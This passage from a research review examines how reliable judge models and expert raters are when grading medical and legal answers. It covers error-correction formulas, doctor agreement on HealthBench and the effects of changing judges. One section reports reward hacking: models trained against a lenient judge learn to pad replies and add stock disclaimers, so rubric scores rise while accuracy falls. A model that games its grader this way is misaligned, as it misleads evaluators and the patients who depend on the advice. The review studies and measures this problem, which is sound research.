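None of these studies has lawyers grade a model's drafting before and after training on exam questions alone. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a training plan that would suit such a test, with five reinforcement learning tasks that move from brief answers to longer legal arguments. Lawyers could grade memos written by the model before training, after the brief-answer tasks and at the end. Alternatively, the base model and both trained models from *CLARITY* could answer the same essay questions, and lawyers could mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

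Until someone runs such a test, the safest inference is that training on exam questions makes a model's conclusions more accurate but doesn't reliably improve its arguments for them. In the dispute over the farmer's field, a trained model might more often conclude that the neighbor should win. But the exam question leaves out the farmer's claim that the 20,000 dollars was rent, so a model trained on that question gets no practice finding the claim in the file or answering it.

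## How reliable rubric grades and expert ratings are

Most measurements of open-ended work depend on a judge model or a few experts, and both make mistakes. Random mistakes make a real change look smaller. If training changes how a model writes, mistakes can also make the model look better when it hasn't improved.

### How grading errors distort a comparison

Suppose a judge accepts a share *s* of good answers and rejects a share *t* of bad ones. If a fraction θ of a model's answers are good, the judge accepts a fraction

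$$p = s\,\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta) = (s+t-1)\,\theta + (1-t)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the judge is equally accurate before and after training, the last term is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by *s* + *t* − 1. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8, this factor is 0.7, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7.

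But suppose training makes the answers longer and the judge misses more of the bad ones, so that *t* falls to 0.7 for the trained model. If both models are right half the time, the judge accepts 55% of the base model's answers and 60% of the trained model's, so the trained model appears 5 points better even though the two are equally accurate. If the trained model were right only 45% of the time, the judge would still accept 57% of its answers, and a loss of 5 points would look like a gain of 2.

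Errors this uneven do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judge models mark answers to biology questions from the exam MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, Mistral Large, *s* + *t* − 1 (0 is no better than chance) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The judges were more accurate on mathematics, but found gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points between two models that were practically tied.

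*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes correcting the score by having people mark a sample of the answers, estimating *s* and *t* from that sample, and solving the formula for θ. For a comparison, though, the sample has to include answers from each model. Applying *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8 to both models in the example above would increase the false gain from 5 points to 7. In Fiedler's biology comparison, using one set of estimates for both models increased the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. A different method, with human marks for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, three times its true size.

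### How far doctors agree with each other and with the judge

HealthBench checked its judge, GPT-4.1, against doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which contain 60,896 decisions by 186 doctors about whether a reply met a criterion. In nearly all of the 29,511 cases, two doctors judged the same reply on the same criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

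Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the doctors said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases, and the doctors disagreed only about a third less often than that.

GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the doctors, here the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The doctors' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. HealthBench's validation also gives a range of 55% to 75% for agreement both between doctors and between doctors and the judge. (This is probably F1 too, since a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies 77.5% plain agreement.)

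The judge matches a doctor about as well as another doctor would. However, two doctors make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many replies. A single judge model marks everything, so a bias toward a certain kind of reply affects every score. The validation also covers only 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. Those 34 are general, while most of the others are specific to one conversation.

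Individual doctors' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their decisions, and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular combinations of doctor, reply and criterion, or from chance. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate those combinations from chance. The small share from leniency helps when comparing models, because scattered disagreement shrinks the measured difference between two models without favouring either one.

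The doctors disagreed most on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and referring emergencies (25.8%), both of which exam items leave out. Missing information seems to be one cause. The disagreement rate was 28.0% when a conversation lacked facts or used ambiguous wording, versus 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference (13.4%). Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling such gaps in the test conversations, although the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Filling them would also make the conversations more like exam vignettes.

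### Changing the judge

Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 mini as the judge for the HealthBench part of their collection because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive. Elsewhere they usually paired GPT-5 mini with a second judge. They used Grok 4.1 Fast for numerical scoring because Gemini 3 Flash gave scores that were far too high.

To pick judges, they showed human graders two judges' verdicts on the same answer without naming the judges, concentrating on answers where the judges disagreed most. For MedCaseReasoning, a set of diagnostic cases, the graders strongly preferred GPT-5 nano. (An appendix instead lists MedExQA as the test where GPT-5 nano won.) This is a sensible way to choose a judge, but it doesn't measure *s* or *t*, or show whether they differ from model to model.

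Changing the judge can easily move a score by more than the training effect being measured. This happened in Ye and colleagues' work, where changing the judge nearly doubled one model's score on HealthBench Hard. Warner and colleagues' HealthBench results can still rank the models they tested, but they aren't comparable with scores given by GPT-4.1.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared possible judges' verdicts on medical rubrics with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's figures. It assumes that the replies met 29% of the criteria, as the same model's replies did on a separate set of prompts.

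| Judge | Agrees with the panel (%) | Wrongly accepts (% of all criteria) | Wrongly rejects (% of all criteria) | *s* + *t* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

The same true gain would look almost twice as large when graded by GPT-OSS-120B as when graded by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of about 3,200 decisions by medical experts, its members reached macro-F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B (0.80). GPT-4o mini scored 0.76.

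### Training against a judge

A model trained on a judge's marks can learn which bad answers that judge accepts, and *t* then falls as training continues. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics twice, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members said it hadn't met. This share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

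The judges made similar mistakes, but GPT-4o mini made them about seven times as often. For example, a criterion for the woman with pain in her side after a flight might require the reply to send her to an emergency department and explain that she may have a blood clot. A judge might accept a reply that sends her to hospital without explaining why, which meets only half of the criterion. It might treat a remark that clots can be dangerous as advice to go to hospital. Or it might accept a comment about poor circulation on long flights as a mention of a clot. Each kind of mistake made up roughly a third of the errors.

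GPT-4o mini gave the model trained on its marks higher and higher scores throughout training. But when GPT-4.1 marked that model on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with GPT-4o mini therefore raised the HealthBench score even though it was a poor judge, but stopping earlier would have been better.

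Running three large models on every criterion takes a lot of compute, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They had the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it gave those replies fell when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), two of which used science questions. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

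In Warner and colleagues' own training run, GPT-5 nano graded diagnostic answers both for the training reward and in the test. Any weakness in its grading that the trained model learned to exploit would therefore raise the test score too.

### Longer answers

Longer answers may contain more useful advice, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests judges on pairs where the longer answer only adds words, and on pairs where the shorter answer is a truncated version of a complete one. Three judges favoured the padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). All four usually identified the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. The questions weren't medical, but the result suggests that judges can detect missing content and still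 favour padding.

Using human graders doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, both people and judge models tended to choose the longer answer, and people did so slightly more. The study didn't control for answer quality, so some of that preference may have been justified, and the raters weren't clinicians.

Rubrics should limit the effect, because the judge has to look for particular content instead of giving an overall impression. But they also legitimately reward length, since a longer reply has room to meet more criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the stronger judge, replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the replies to a given prompt grew longer, they also tended to meet more of the criteria that require particular content (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such relation for criteria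 that penalise errors or unwanted content.

### Faults that the criteria leave out

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria in its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their training rubrics rewarded a reply for including something, and 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a doctor can list what a good reply should mention but can't foresee every way a reply might be wrong, confusing or padded.

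To see what the rubrics missed, they had the three panel models compare replies from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the base model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Prompts like those in training, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
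|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but its overall rating fell. Its replies became more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

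The ratings without a rubric aren't neutral, however. The panel was instructed to count false claims, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. These instructions guard against a bias towards long replies, but they also favour the base model's shorter ones. The HealthBench result was fairly close, and the majority of the panel preferred the base model in 407 of the 718 comparisons with a clear winner (57%). Replies that met more of the content criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false didn't rise. A patient given twice as many facts and twice as many mistakes may be better or worse off, depending on which mistakes. No clinician took part in this comparison, so it can't settle whether the care got worse, but it does show that a rising HealthBench score isn't enough to establish that the care got better.

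### Learning the style of the test

A model can also overfit to rubrics in general. Even if the criteria are sound and the judge is accurate, the rubrics used in training and testing may come from people or models with similar habits. The model then learns what their rubrics usually include, and its score rises more than the quality of its advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train their model on HealthBench, yet its HealthBench score rose by almost half. In their own tests, the model improved most on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor before acting. It met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% after. For the woman with chest pain, advice to see a doctor could save her life if it conveys the urgency. But a model can earn much of this credit by adding the same sentence to every reply, including replies to people who don't need a doctor.

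Another of their measurements suggests that scores depend heavily on knowing the rubric. When they put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored its replies 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with GPT-4o mini as the judge never raised the model's score above 0.38. The comparison favors the prompted model, because many criteria state facts that the reply should contain. Still, the untrained model could already write replies that score well when given the rubric, and rubric training may partly teach the model to guess the criteria.

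This makes the very large gains in *ConRub-Med* and similar work hard to interpret, even when the training rubrics contain no HealthBench criteria. A fairer test would have doctors who haven't seen any rubric compare the trained model's replies with those of an untrained model given a good general prompt. If the doctors didn't prefer the trained model's replies, most of the gain would be skill at the benchmark.

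### What expert ratings can and can't fix

Having doctors or lawyers rate the answers avoids some of these problems, but expert studies are usually small. Three clinicians rated the explanations from ClinMPO, and a single expert marked each subject of the Japanese bar essays. A marker's strictness has little effect on a comparison between two models if the same person marks both.

The number of cases also matters. The doctors compared 97 pairs of simulated consultations and preferred the trained model in 87.6% of them. The margin of sampling error is about 7 points, so that preference is clearly not due to chance, at least for those doctors and cases.

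Raters can sometimes tell which model wrote a reply even when the names are hidden. If one model asks many more questions or writes in a much tidier style, a rater can learn to recognise it after a few pairs, and may then grade its replies on what they expect from that model. Researchers could easily check for this by asking raters at the end to guess which replies came from the trained model; if most guess correctly, the blinding failed. Raters can also lose their independence by seeing a judge model's verdict first, as Nananukul and Kejriwal's reviewer did.

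Raters' tendency to favor fluent writing is perhaps the hardest problem to remove. The clinicians rated ClinMPO's explanations clearer after training, even where the answer was still wrong. They weren't mistaken to credit clarity, but a single overall rating would have mixed it with correctness. An expert checking a reply of several thousand words may also trust the parts that sound competent. It helps to rate content and presentation separately and to have raters look up the facts, as the law graduate did with the citations in the Japanese essays.

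### The case for rubrics, and the comparisons that survive

Without a rubric, each rater still has to decide what matters, but nobody else can see or dispute the decision. A rubric also shows which qualities improved and which got worse. HealthBench's separate scores showed that one model had become more complete but worse at communicating, which a single overall score would have hidden.

Judge models don't seem less reliable than people. Borgohain and Mariathas cite results from the medical test collection MedHELM, where a jury of language models reached a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 among clinicians (1 would be perfect). They attribute the jury's higher score to greater consistency, not better judgment. Some known faults of judge models can also be fixed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality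 from 2.26 points to 0.95. Researchers can also penalize errors and padding more heavily.

How far a gain can be trusted depends on how much the judge's accuracy would have to change to produce it. This table shows, for three gains, how many more bad answers or unmet criteria the judge would have to accept after training if the model hadn't improved. The calculation assumes that the judge marked the base model correctly and treats the HealthBench score as the share of criteria met.

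| Comparison | Before | After | Extra bad answers or unmet criteria accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers after training on options (Taveekitworachai and colleagues) | 43.2 | 46.3 | 5% |
| Open questions after training on multiple choice (Qiu, Ting and colleagues) | 49.4 | 54.0 | 9% |
| HealthBench Hard after rubric training (*ConRub-Med*, smaller model) | 6.3 | 39.0 | 35% |

A shift of 5 points is plausible because GPT-4o mini wrongly accepts about 15% of unmet criteria even before a model has trained against it. The 3-point gain on short answers is therefore uncertain. The 4.6-point gain is a little more reliable because the answers became shorter. The HealthBench gain is too large to be explained by the errors of a judge that wasn't used in training, so the replies almost certainly meet more criteria, whether or not the advice is better.

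Judging errors are also too small to explain other large differences. For them to explain AlphaMed's fall from 43.2% to 9.5% on short answers, the judge would have had to start rejecting more than three quarters of the good answers. Most of the 31-point gap between questions with and without options remains after allowing for these errors. Exam scores need no judge, so the errors don't affect the finding that rubric training hardly changed those scores. Differences of two or three points between rival companies' models on HealthBench are unreliable, as is any comparison between scores from different judges.
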